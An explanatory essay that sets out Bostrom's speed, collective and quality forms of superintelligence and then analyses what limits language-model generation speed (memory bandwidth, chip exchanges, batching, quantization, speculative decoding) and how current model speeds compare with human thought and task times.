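# Speed, Number or Quality: Which Superhuman Advantage AI Scaling Is Delivering

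## What it means to be superhuman in speed, in number or in quality

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general kinds of thinking. A chess program does not count, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. Interest in the idea has grown with the success of AI scaling, which improves AI systems through more computing power, more data and larger models. But an intellect can outperform people in different ways. Software that designs bridges as well as a good engineer, but a thousand times faster, would outperform the engineer. So would a million programs that each work at the engineer's pace, or one program that designs a bridge no engineer would ever have thought of. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defined these three possibilities in *Superintelligence* (2014).

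### The three forms

Bostrom describes a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", meaning faster by several factors of ten. His example is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original did, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do roughly a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. It would be no cleverer than the person whose brain it simulates, and it would gain little on tasks that have to wait for the physical world. A falling teacup would seem to it to hang in the air, and at a speedup of a million, a signal crossing the globe at the speed of light would feel as slow as a jet flight feels to a passenger today.

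A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Firms, academic fields and countries are ordinary collective intelligences, and people know from experience that they do well at work that divides into parts that different members can finish and check separately. Bostrom's example of the superhuman version is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with today's communications and a million times today's population. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre appears once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. The threshold is deliberately high, and a 50% rise in the real world's population would fall far short of it.

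Whether larger numbers produce such gains is disputed. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, one participant pointed out that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, whereas the far larger number of trained composers alive today has not produced a thousand Mozarts. By the same participant's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists rose. Others answered that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and that cutting science back to its size in the 1700s would surely slow it down. The count is informal and cannot settle the dispute, but it is relevant to the definition of collective superintelligence, which is based on performance rather than headcount, so a vast population that got little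 done would not qualify.

Quality superintelligence is harder to picture. Bostrom defines it as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter", but admits that the notion is murky because nobody has encountered a mind above the human range. He explains it by comparing humans with other animals. Some large animals, such as elephants and whales, probably have brains with more raw computing power than a human brain, yet they have no complex language and very little ability to plan far ahead. Numbers do not explain the gap either, since ants live in large, well-ordered societies, while a small isolated band of hunter-gatherers has many of the distinctly human abilities. That leaves the architecture of the human brain as the explanation. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Bostrom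 also cites congenital amusia, a condition in which an otherwise normal person cannot recognise a simple tune. If one person can lack a specific talent like that, there may be talents that every human lacks and that a machine could have.

Superhuman quality seems to differ from superhuman speed in practice but not in principle. In principle, a person with unlimited paper and time can carry out any computation by following the rules of a Turing machine, a simple abstract model of a computer. Bostrom grants this but judges a mind by what it achieves with finite memory and in a reasonable time. Someone with an IQ of 85 could learn to execute a Turing machine's rules but would presumably never come up with general relativity.

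The forms also suit different tasks. Speed helps most with long series of steps that must be done in order, and numbers help most with problems that can be split into parallel pieces or that call for many skills. Bostrom tentatively suggests that quality would be the most capable form, because some problems may be too hard for any number of lesser minds. For example, he doubts that an office building full of literary hacks could write a novel as good as Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

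Over a longer period these differences could disappear. Any one of the forms could develop the technology to build the others, and sooner than people could build any of them starting from today's technology. A very fast mind, for example, might do centuries of AI research in a few months and design a better thinker than itself. Bostrom says the forms therefore have equal "indirect reach", as opposed to "direct reach", which is what each can do unaided. A good deal may still depend on how long it would take to get from one form to the next.

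### How a language model works

Scaling has produced systems built on language models, not brain emulations. A language model, the core of today's leading systems, is a program that takes in text and continues it. It handles text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. The model contains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. Those strengths make up most of the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned.

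Training sets a model's parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model on narrower sets of examples and reward it for good outputs. Acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers train each model once, and its parameters ordinarily stay fixed afterwards.

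Running a trained model is called inference. The network takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, a process called autoregressive generation. Because each token depends on all those before it, the basic procedure takes 1,000 passes in sequence to produce an answer of 1,000 tokens. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once, including the instructions, documents and its own output so far. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token unless something brings it back in.

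Many current models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. This uses more computation per question and often gives a better answer. Researchers call the computation used for longer reasoning or repeated attempts "test-time compute". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in ability came largely from bigger models and training runs, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and test-time compute.

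Since inference leaves the parameters unchanged, many sessions can use the same ones at the same time. Each running session is a copy, or instance, of the model. Copies differ only in the text they are processing and in the randomness in picking tokens. For example, one may be working on a tax question while another works on proving a theorem. A copy becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and let it work over many steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model writes the next command.

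The number of chips in use is a poor guide to the number of minds at work. Bostrom counts autonomous agents, so in his scheme one emulation on a massively parallel computer is a single fast mind, not a collective. Likewise, one copy of a large language model may run on many chips, and the same set of chips can serve many copies at once.

### A yardstick for each form

The simplest measure of speed is how many tokens per second one copy of a model generates in a single stream. At 100 tokens per second, a copy writes about 75 English words per second. This figure is easy to obtain but can mislead, because a model that writes ten times as fast as its rival but needs ten times as many tokens to reach the same answer takes just as long.

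For number, a bare count of copies would mislead, because a copy does not keep a person's hours or work at a person's pace. The better unit is the human-equivalent, the amount of AI output that matches one person's work over the same period, and the yardstick is how many of these can run at once. Take a copy that does a certain job five times as fast as an employee, and that runs 24 hours a day against the employee's eight. It is worth 5 × 3 = 15 human-equivalents, and a thousand such copies are worth 15,000. In general:

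human-equivalents = copies × relative speed × relative working hours

This calculation makes sense only for tasks that the copies can do to the same standard. It already includes speed, so the total can rise tenfold without any extra copies, which makes it hard to treat number as a separate advantage. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) imagine millions or billions of instances of a human-level system, each also running orders of magnitude faster. How many human-equivalents those instances amount to depends on the other two factors.

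Unlike speed and number, quality has no unit. The best available measure is the hardest work a system does well, compared with what the best people can do. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difficulty with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, and ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one. It is not obvious what ten times the quality would mean.

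Doing a task well has to include doing it reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that the same system can excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. One spectacular success is therefore weak evidence of how well a system does other tasks.

### Why the forms are hard to separate

In practice the forms overlap, partly because they all depend on the same computing power. Genewein and colleagues point out that more of it allows larger training runs, more running instances and longer reasoning. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can use them to train a better model, to run more copies of the present one, or to let fewer copies write faster or think for longer. Forecasting how much computing power will exist is therefore not enough to forecast speed, number or quality. Genewein and colleagues also note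 that running more instances of a system makes no single instance more intelligent, although an organisation of them might be collectively much more capable.

Finished work also reveals little about which advantage produced it. One recent feat that Genewein and colleagues list is AI's translation of Bun, a codebase of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. From the new code alone, it would be hard to tell whether one very fast copy wrote it, hundreds of slower copies took a few files each, or a model with an unusual grasp of both languages got most of it right at the first attempt. The problem is worse in mathematics, where a checking program may have rejected a thousand failed attempts before accepting one correct proof, so the result of many attempts can look like the result of higher quality.

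*Superintelligence 5* raises the possibility that number is not a separate way of being more intelligent. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones, but adding minds seems to be mainly a way to get thinking done faster or better. A single mind that was fast enough could do the parts of a divided task in turn, without having to communicate with other minds. The notes consider one exception, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but dismiss it because a fast mind could adopt different approaches at different times. This reasoning is probably too hasty for language models, because one copy's context window limits how much of a large job it can take into account, and a hundred copies have a hundred windows. According to Bostrom, the line between number and quality can also blur, because a collective whose members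 communicate and coordinate well enough may eventually become one unified intellect, and so a quality superintelligence.

Genewein and colleagues mostly avoid the distinction. They allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. It must outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Several mixtures of speed, number and quality could meet that standard.

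To isolate one form of advantage, an experimenter has to hold the others constant. If two models get the same number of attempts and the same token allowance, a difference in the hardest problem they solve reflects the models rather than the resources behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public knows little about how companies develop and evaluate most of their advanced models, so outsiders often cannot check whether a comparison was controlled in this way. Wide knowledge does not fit neatly into any of the three forms. A model that has memorised large parts of the internet is not thereby faster, more numerous or better at reasoning, and Genewein and colleagues list this ability separately from both processing speed and copying.

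## What limits how fast one copy can think

A language model thinks by generating text, so the speed of one copy depends on how long its hardware takes to produce each token. When a set of chips serves only one copy, it spends most of that time moving data from memory into the chips and between chips, so the chips' calculating power has little effect on speed.

### How chips produce a token

The parameters of a language model form a stack of layers, and Meta's Llama 2 70B has 80 of them. Each layer first relates the newest token to the text before it (attention), then passes the result through a feed-forward network. The system stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text for every new token. Each copy has its own cache, which grows with every token the copy reads or writes.

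Parameters and caches normally sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside each AI chip. To produce a token, the chips read the first layer's active parameters (those the model uses for that token) and that layer's part of the cache. They do the arithmetic and move on to the second layer, which needs the first layer's result. After the last layer, the software picks a token, and work on the next one can't start until then. The chips then have to read the parameters again, because a large model is far too big to keep on the chips themselves.

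The arithmetic is quick by comparison, at about two operations per active parameter. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives figures for a small model with 7 billion parameters on a single Nvidia A100 chip. At two bytes per parameter, the model occupies 14 gigabytes, and the chip's memory delivers 2,039 gigabytes per second. Reading the parameters therefore takes about 7 milliseconds, which limits a single stream to roughly 145 tokens per second, while the arithmetic units could handle about 10,000. The imbalance has been growing. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the speed of Nvidia's chips at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

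Developers get past the limits of one chip's memory by splitting every layer across several chips, which read their shares at the same time. This pools the chips' bandwidth, but each chip ends up with only a partial result, and all of them have to exchange and add up these results before any can continue. *SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) counts two such exchanges in every layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward network.

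### The bound and a worked example

Adding the two costs gives a lower bound on the time per token:

time per token ≥ (bytes read ÷ total memory bandwidth) + (layers × exchanges per layer × delay per exchange)

Computers often do two things at once so that only the longer delay counts. Liu (2026) points out in *Think Before You Grid-Search* that a lone copy offers little opportunity for this, because each layer has to wait for the one before it. Liu therefore treats the sum of the delays as the minimum for a single stream. Chips can beat this minimum by fetching some of the next layer's parameters while they wait for an exchange to finish, but their internal memory has room for only a small part of a large layer unless the system has dozens of chips.

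Take an imaginary model with 100 billion active parameters, stored at one byte each, on eight chips that can each read 8 terabytes (8,000 gigabytes) per second. Together the chips read 64 terabytes per second, so the 100 gigabytes of parameters take 1.56 milliseconds. Suppose the model has 80 layers with two exchanges in each, and that an exchange takes 5 microseconds (millionths of a second). The exchanges then add 80 × 2 × 5 = 800 microseconds, or 0.8 milliseconds. The total is 2.36 milliseconds per token, or about 420 tokens per second. More chips shorten the reading but not the exchanges:

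| Chips | Reading (ms) | Exchanges (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 420 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 630 |
| 32 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 840 |
| 128 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1,110 |

Even with unlimited chips the exchanges would still take 0.8 milliseconds, so this design can never pass 1,250 tokens per second.

The example leaves out the cache, which is small for a short text but not for a long one. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) calculates that Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, has to read 36 gigabytes of cache per token at a context of 100,000 tokens. Reading an extra 36 gigabytes per token would slow the eight-chip system from 420 to about 340 tokens per second. Contexts of that size are normal in agent work. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report results from a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions. For one model,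 the median input was 88,000 tokens per request, and a tenth of the requests exceeded 272,000.

### How long an exchange takes

The result depends heavily on the 5-microsecond figure, and real systems vary widely. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *flash-comm*, timed a one-kilobyte exchange at 2.5 to 3.3 microseconds on servers with three recent kinds of Nvidia chip. For eight kilobytes and eight chips, measurements by Taneja and colleagues imply about 4 to 5 microseconds. But Liu found about 33 microseconds on a cluster of 16 chips, and attributed the delay to the software that launches the exchange because it was the same within a server as between servers. At 33 microseconds, the imaginary model would produce only about 145 tokens per second.

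Much of this delay comes from coordination and almost none from distance, since light travels 1.5 kilometres in 5 microseconds and the chips in one server are very close together. A chip must confirm that its neighbour's result is ready before reading it, and the neighbour must not overwrite the result too soon. On Nvidia's B300 chips, Wang and colleagues found that a separate synchronisation step took 4.33 microseconds, longer than an entire one-kilobyte exchange. They instead attached a signal to each block of data to show that it is ready, which shortened the time per token by 1.7% to 6.8%. Taneja and colleagues have the chips fetch the data first and check afterwards that it was ready. With some related changes, this cut the exchange time by up to half and raised the speed of two models by 13% and 19%.

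Different assumptions about the delay also account for much of the difference between published estimates of the maximum speed. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, Erdil calculates a maximum of 122 tokens per second on Nvidia's H100 chips, even with speculative decoding, a shortcut explained below. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia, get 776 without it, on 128 chips with slightly faster memory. Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer, each taking at least 10.8 microseconds, including the time to launch the computation around it. Davies and colleagues assume three exchanges of 1.5 microseconds each. The total delay per layer is therefore at least 43 microseconds in Erdil's estimate and 4.5 in Nvidia's. Of the 2026 measurements, Liu's 33 microseconds per exchange is longer than either study assumes. Those of roughly 2.5 to 5 microseconds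 fall between the two assumptions, but they come from small groups of chips, while the Nvidia estimate depends on a delay of 1.5 microseconds across 128. The Nvidia estimate is probably best read as what excellent engineering could achieve, and Erdil's as closer to what ordinary software achieved in 2024.

### Why more chips can make a copy slower

The table above overstates the speed of large systems because it holds the delay fixed. The delay grows with the number of chips that have to synchronize. In a simplified version of the model, Erdil puts it at roughly 2 × (√N − 1) microseconds for a system of N chips. Adding chips reduces reading time but increases exchange time, so past some point every added chip slows the copy down, regardless of budget. With this formula and four exchanges per layer, the imaginary model is fastest on about 12 chips, at about 380 tokens per second. For real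 models on H100 chips, the same formula gives a maximum of 234 tokens per second on 26 chips for Llama 3 70B, and 86 tokens per second on 79 chips for Google's PaLM-540B.

At the best number of chips, the time per token varies roughly with the cube root of the bytes to read divided by one chip's bandwidth, so doubling the memory bandwidth cuts that time by only about 20%. This may be one reason hardware has raised per-copy speed rather slowly. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the bandwidth of one HBM stack rose from 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026, doubling about every three years. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips, from the V100 to the H100, brought only about 25% more tokens per second at the same cost per token.

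Measurements show the same diminishing returns. When Taneja and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B from one H200 chip to eight, the time per token fell from 2.73 to 1.43 milliseconds, so eight times the bandwidth gave less than twice the speed. With eight chips, exchanging data between them took 30% of the time.

Real systems can also fall well short of the bound because of delays it leaves out. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran single streams of small models on four kinds of Nvidia chip, one chip at a time, so there were no exchanges between chips. In the main test, the slowest chip reached 81% of the speed its memory allowed, while the H100, which has 11 times the bandwidth, reached only 27%. A processor has to launch each of the many small operations in a layer, and on a fast chip these launches take a noticeable share of the time. Recording the sequence of launches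 once and replaying it made the H100 about 26% faster but barely helped the slowest chip. Chen used general-purpose software; specialised programs avoid most of this overhead by fusing the whole computation into a single operation.

### Reading a prompt is faster than writing an answer

A copy faces a different limit when it reads text than when it writes it. All the tokens of a prompt exist from the start, so the chips can process thousands of them together in each layer. They load the parameters once for the whole batch, so arithmetic, rather than memory, limits the speed. Engineers call the reading phase prefill and the writing phase decode, and many operators run the two on separate groups of chips.

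The system reads much faster than it writes. Suppose each of the eight chips in the example can do 2.25 million billion operations per second, the figure Davies and colleagues use for a current chip, and achieves half of that in practice. At 200 billion operations per token, the system reads about 45,000 tokens per second, ignoring the extra arithmetic that attention requires in long texts. It could read a 100,000-token document in little more than 2 seconds, but would need about 4 minutes to write one of the same length. A chain of thought is generated at the slower writing speed, since the model has to write its reasoning before it can use it.

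Reading still delays the start of an answer, so a rate that leaves out the wait overstates how fast a copy works. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark of AI hardware that includes the coding sessions mentioned above. The firm's *About InferenceX* describes a measure that divides the tokens in an answer by the whole time since the request. The median answer in the coding sessions was 413 tokens long. At 420 tokens per second, it takes about a second to write, but a 2-second wait for the first token brings the effective rate below 140 tokens per second. Waits of about that length are common. Quilici and colleagues expect the 90th-percentile wait in most production systems for agents to fall between 0.2 and 5 seconds.

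### One fast copy or many slower ones

Because a single stream leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle, operators usually serve many streams together, which is called batching. The chips read a layer's parameters once and use them for the next token of every stream in the batch. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, with short texts and a single chip, adding streams doesn't slow any of them down until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which happens at about 300 streams on an H100. Up to that point, throughput (the total output of the chips) rises in proportion to the number of streams.

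In practice, adding streams slows each one. The streams share the model's parameters, but each needs its own cache. For Llama 3.1 405B, Davies and colleagues calculate a total of 504 gigabytes of cache for 32 streams with 64,000 tokens of context each, more than the model itself occupies. The chips also exchange more data as the batch grows. In tests on eight H200 chips, Taneja and colleagues found that the time per token rose more than 3.5-fold between one stream and 256. Each copy therefore ran at less than a third of its original speed, though total output rose by as much as 70 times.

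The first extra copies bring by far the largest gain in efficiency for the speed each copy loses. On the 128-chip system that Davies and colleagues model, a single copy of Llama 3 70B with a short context could generate 2,059 tokens per second. Slowing it to 1,913 would let the system run enough other copies to raise output per watt almost 30-fold. At the other extreme, the same chips could run nearly 20,000 copies at 42 tokens per second each, for a total of 822,000. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, memory would run out at about 600 copies.

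An operator who wants the most output per chip will therefore run many fairly slow copies. Running a fast copy is worthwhile only if the extra speed justifies the lost throughput, which it evidently does for some customers. Erdil found that the speeds and prices offered in 2024 made sense if the value of a token rose with roughly the cube of its speed, so that a customer would pay about eight times as much per token for twice the speed. InferenceX plots speed per user against throughput per chip because neither number is very informative alone.

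### Ways round the limit

The simplest way to cut the reading time is to store each parameter in fewer bits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the maximum speed for a single stream as bandwidth divided by model size, so going from 16 bits to 4 should quadruple it. But the exchanges would take as long as before, so halving the imaginary model to 4 bits per parameter would raise its speed from 420 to about 630 tokens per second, the same gain as from doubling the chips. The gain also depends on the software. On a cheap Nvidia chip, Chen tried three methods of 4-bit storage on a model that took 62 milliseconds per token at 16 bits. One cut the time to 17 milliseconds, but the others cut it only to 45 and 59. Using fewer bits also adds rounding errors, which can make a model less accurate.

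A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the chips have less to read. In a mixture-of-experts model, the most common kind, each feed-forward network is divided into many blocks, called experts, and only a few of them are used for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has about 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. At one byte per parameter, the eight chips in the example would need 25 milliseconds to read them all but only 0.77 milliseconds to read the active ones. All 1.6 trillion still have to fit in memory, and Ma and Patterson note that this requires larger systems and more communication between chips. Batching also reduces the advantage, because different streams use different experts. Liu calculates that in a model that uses 8 of 256 experts per token, a batch of 64 streams uses about 87% of them.

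With 49 billion active parameters at 4 bits each, reading them would take 0.38 milliseconds in the example. If the model still had 80 layers, it would generate about 850 tokens per second, and the exchanges would take up two-thirds of the time.

Other designers have attacked the memory itself. Chips from the companies Groq and Cerebras hold the model in SRAM, very fast memory on the chip, in place of HBM beside it. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, an independent comparison of accelerators, list the following figures:

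| Chip | Memory for the model | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 |
| Groq | 0.23 GB | 80 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 |

The Cerebras chip is an entire silicon wafer, so it has room for 44 gigabytes of memory. Golden and colleagues found that on the small Llama 3.1 8B, the Cerebras chip needed 23% of the H100's time per token, and Groq's system needed 30%. The Cerebras chip has some 6,000 times the H100's memory bandwidth but was only about 4 times as fast, which suggests that faster memory helps little once other delays dominate.

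The main drawback of these designs is limited memory capacity. The 100 gigabytes of the imaginary model would fill three Cerebras wafers or more than 430 Groq chips, before counting any cache. When Golden and colleagues modelled a 70-billion-parameter model, Groq's chips offered one of the best combinations of speed and energy use only if communication added no overhead. A Cerebras system also draws 80% of its rated power when idle, compared with 20% for the Nvidia chips, so it has to be busy much of the time to be efficient. According to Ma and Patterson, both companies had to add external memory as language models outgrew their chips. Davies and colleagues find that on-chip designs are close to ten times less cost-effective at low speeds, where HBM systems can batch many streams. Nvidia sells HBM systems, but the independent comparison found a similar pattern, with Cerebras ahead for small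 batches and conventional chips catching up as batches grow.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation without changing the hardware. It works because a model can process existing text faster than it can generate new text. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model then processes the whole draft in a single pass, as it would a prompt, and computes the probability of each token. The software accepts or rejects the tokens in order by a rule that compares the two models' probabilities. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected distribution. The output has exactly the same distribution as text generated by the large model alone, so quality does not suffer.

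The gain depends on how often the large model accepts a drafted token. If it accepts each one with probability α, and the draft has γ tokens, Erdil gives the average yield of a round as:

tokens per round = (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)

Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At a rate of 0.8, a draft of five tokens yields 3.4 tokens on average. If the small model takes half a millisecond per token, a round in the example takes 2.36 + 5 × 0.5 = 4.86 milliseconds, and the speed rises from 420 to about 690 tokens per second. Longer drafts would not help, because each later token is less likely to be accepted. Even if drafting took no time, the yield could not exceed 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 tokens per round.

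Speculative decoding requires extra arithmetic, some of it wasted on rejected tokens, and this matters more when a large batch already keeps the arithmetic units busy. Sparse models benefit less. By the formula Liu uses for batches, five drafted tokens use nearly five times as many experts as one, so checking them together does little to reduce the reading of expert parameters. The method is nevertheless in routine use, and some models now draft their own tokens without a separate small model.

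Diffusion language models produce all the tokens at once in rough form, instead of from left to right, and then improve them over repeated passes. As Ma and Patterson describe the method, which is better known from image generation, the time depends on the number of passes rather than the number of tokens. Suppose the imaginary model were a diffusion model that needed 50 passes to write a passage of 1,000 tokens. Each pass would process all the tokens, which takes about 11 milliseconds even if the chips reach their full arithmetic speed, plus 0.8 milliseconds for the exchanges. The passage would take about 0.6 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds token by token. That is only 4 times as fast, even though the model makes one-twentieth as many passes, because arithmetic has become the limit. Ma and Patterson consider this limit easier to raise, since computing power is relatively easy to supply.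 Quality may be the harder problem. The model cannot fit tokens it settles in the same pass to one another's final form, so using fewer passes risks incoherent text.

Davies and colleagues studied how much faster large models could run on ordinary hardware. They estimate that faster memory, including memory stacked directly on the computing chip, could bring these models to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens per second with 128,000 tokens of context. They think reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms that produce more tokens in parallel.

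## How fast models work today compared with people

People speak English at roughly 150 words per minute and read it silently at about 240. Verbal thought is faster, at around 380 words per minute according to the research organisation Epoch AI. That is about 8 tokens per second, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Verbal thought is the nearest human counterpart to a model's chain of thought, but the comparison is loose because people also think in images and solve some problems without words.

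### Measured speeds

At standard settings, leading models write roughly 6 to 12 times as fast as a person thinks in words. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured Anthropic's strongest general-purpose model at 103 tokens per second in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's everyday model, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports 78.1 for the Chinese model.

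Anthropic also sells a fast mode. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that it can raise Fable 5.2's speed by up to 2.5 times for double the price per token. Opus 5 has a fast mode with about the same gain. Applying that factor to the measured speeds gives the following comparison:

| | Tokens per second | Multiple of verbal thought |
|---|---|---|
| Human speech | 3.3 | 0.4 |
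| Human silent reading | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Human verbal thought | 8.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 103 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 130 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to about 260 | 30 |

Twice the price looks cheap for tokens that arrive 2.5 times as fast. Erdil inferred from 2024 prices that a token's value rises with the cube of its speed. If so, the faster tokens are worth about 16 times as much.

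Specialized chips run models much faster than this. In 2024 Cerebras announced about 1,800 tokens per second for the small Llama 3.1 8B and 969 for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than 100 times the speed of verbal thought. Ordinary services in 2026 are much slower, so their speeds probably depend more on what is profitable for operators than on what hardware can do.

It is hard to establish a trend in speed since 2023 because published figures come from different models, services and measurement methods. The best recent evidence for a rise at the frontier is that Fable 5.2 generates tokens up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, which was in use about two months earlier. Serving fewer copies at once can also make a model faster, but it normally raises the cost per token. Anthropic cut its prices by 20% at the same time, so some of the gain probably came from better efficiency. It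 would take nine successive gains of 30% to make a model ten times as fast.

DeepSeek V4 Pro uses just 49 billion parameters per token but runs more slowly than Fable 5.2, so these figures don't suggest that only smaller models have become fast. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effects of hardware and batching.

### Tokens per task

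Models lose much of this speed when they reason at length before answering. At its maximum effort setting, Fable 5.2 takes 232 seconds to produce the first token of its answer, while a model that didn't reason first could start almost at once. In that time it could write almost 24,000 tokens, equivalent to about 47 minutes of human verbal thought.

The difference is just as large over whole tasks. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines scores from nine tests, Fable 5.2 averages 44.1 minutes of computing per task, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for similar models. It wrote 275 million tokens over all nine tests, compared with a median of 72.8 million. At 103 tokens per second, a model can write about 270,000 tokens in 44 minutes, slightly more than Epoch AI's figure for a person's working day. Fable 5.2 also had the highest score in its class, so users who choose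 this setting give up speed for quality.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. An hour of verbal thought is about 30,000 tokens, so GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many. The extra tokens cancel much, and sometimes all, of its advantage in writing speed. The ratio varies with the task, and Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need by this measure.

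Models produce much longer outputs now that they reason at length before answering, but newer models do not always use more tokens than their predecessors. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's Astra used a third as many tokens on coding tasks as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and scored slightly higher. By contrast, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol used about 10% to 30% more tokens than GPT-6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), but was also more capable.

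Shorter reasoning can speed up a task as much as faster hardware can. By November, OpenAI's models offered most of the best combinations of score and tokens per task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) names Fable 5.2 as the only model from another company that no other model beat on both score and token use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model needed about 40 minutes per task in a simulated test of computer use, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and completed more of the tasks.

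### From tokens per second to hours saved

The time from the start of a job to a usable result has three main parts:

elapsed time = (tokens ÷ tokens per second) + tool time + review time

Suppose a job takes a programmer eight hours and a model needs 100,000 tokens for each of those hours, the low end of the range for GPT-5. The model has to write 800,000 tokens, which takes about 2.2 hours at Fable 5.2's speed. Suppose also that software tests and other tools run for half an hour and the programmer spends an hour checking the result.

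| Writing speed | Writing (hours) | Tools and review (hours) | Total (hours) | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 tokens per second | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 258 tokens per second | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

The model's writing is 12 times as fast as the programmer's thinking, but the job finishes only about twice as fast. Even if writing took no time, the job would finish only 5.3 times as fast. At the high end of the range, the model would need 8 million tokens, which would take almost 22 hours to write at the standard speed, so the programmer would finish first.

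In all of these cases, the programmer's own labour falls from eight hours to one, provided the programmer has something else to do while the model works. Claims about speed often mix working hours with elapsed time, but a large saving in working hours need not mean that the result arrives much sooner.

### AI and people on the same task

Some of the largest measured time savings are in drafting. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that an AI system called AutoIND cut the time needed to write first drafts of drug-application documents by about 97%, making drafting over 30 times as fast. Experts still had to correct terminology, clarify the emphasis and check that nothing was missing, so the speedup for finished documents was smaller.

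In the climate study *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), scientists worked closely with an AI assistant to write an assessment. They estimated that a comparable task without it would have taken from 100 to more than 200 person-hours. All of them reported at least a twofold speed-up, with just over half estimating two to three times and 31% estimating more than ten. The estimates varied widely even though the scientists worked on the same project, which suggests that the figures are rough. The scientists also added most of the final report's content themselves, and none of them fully trusted the AI.

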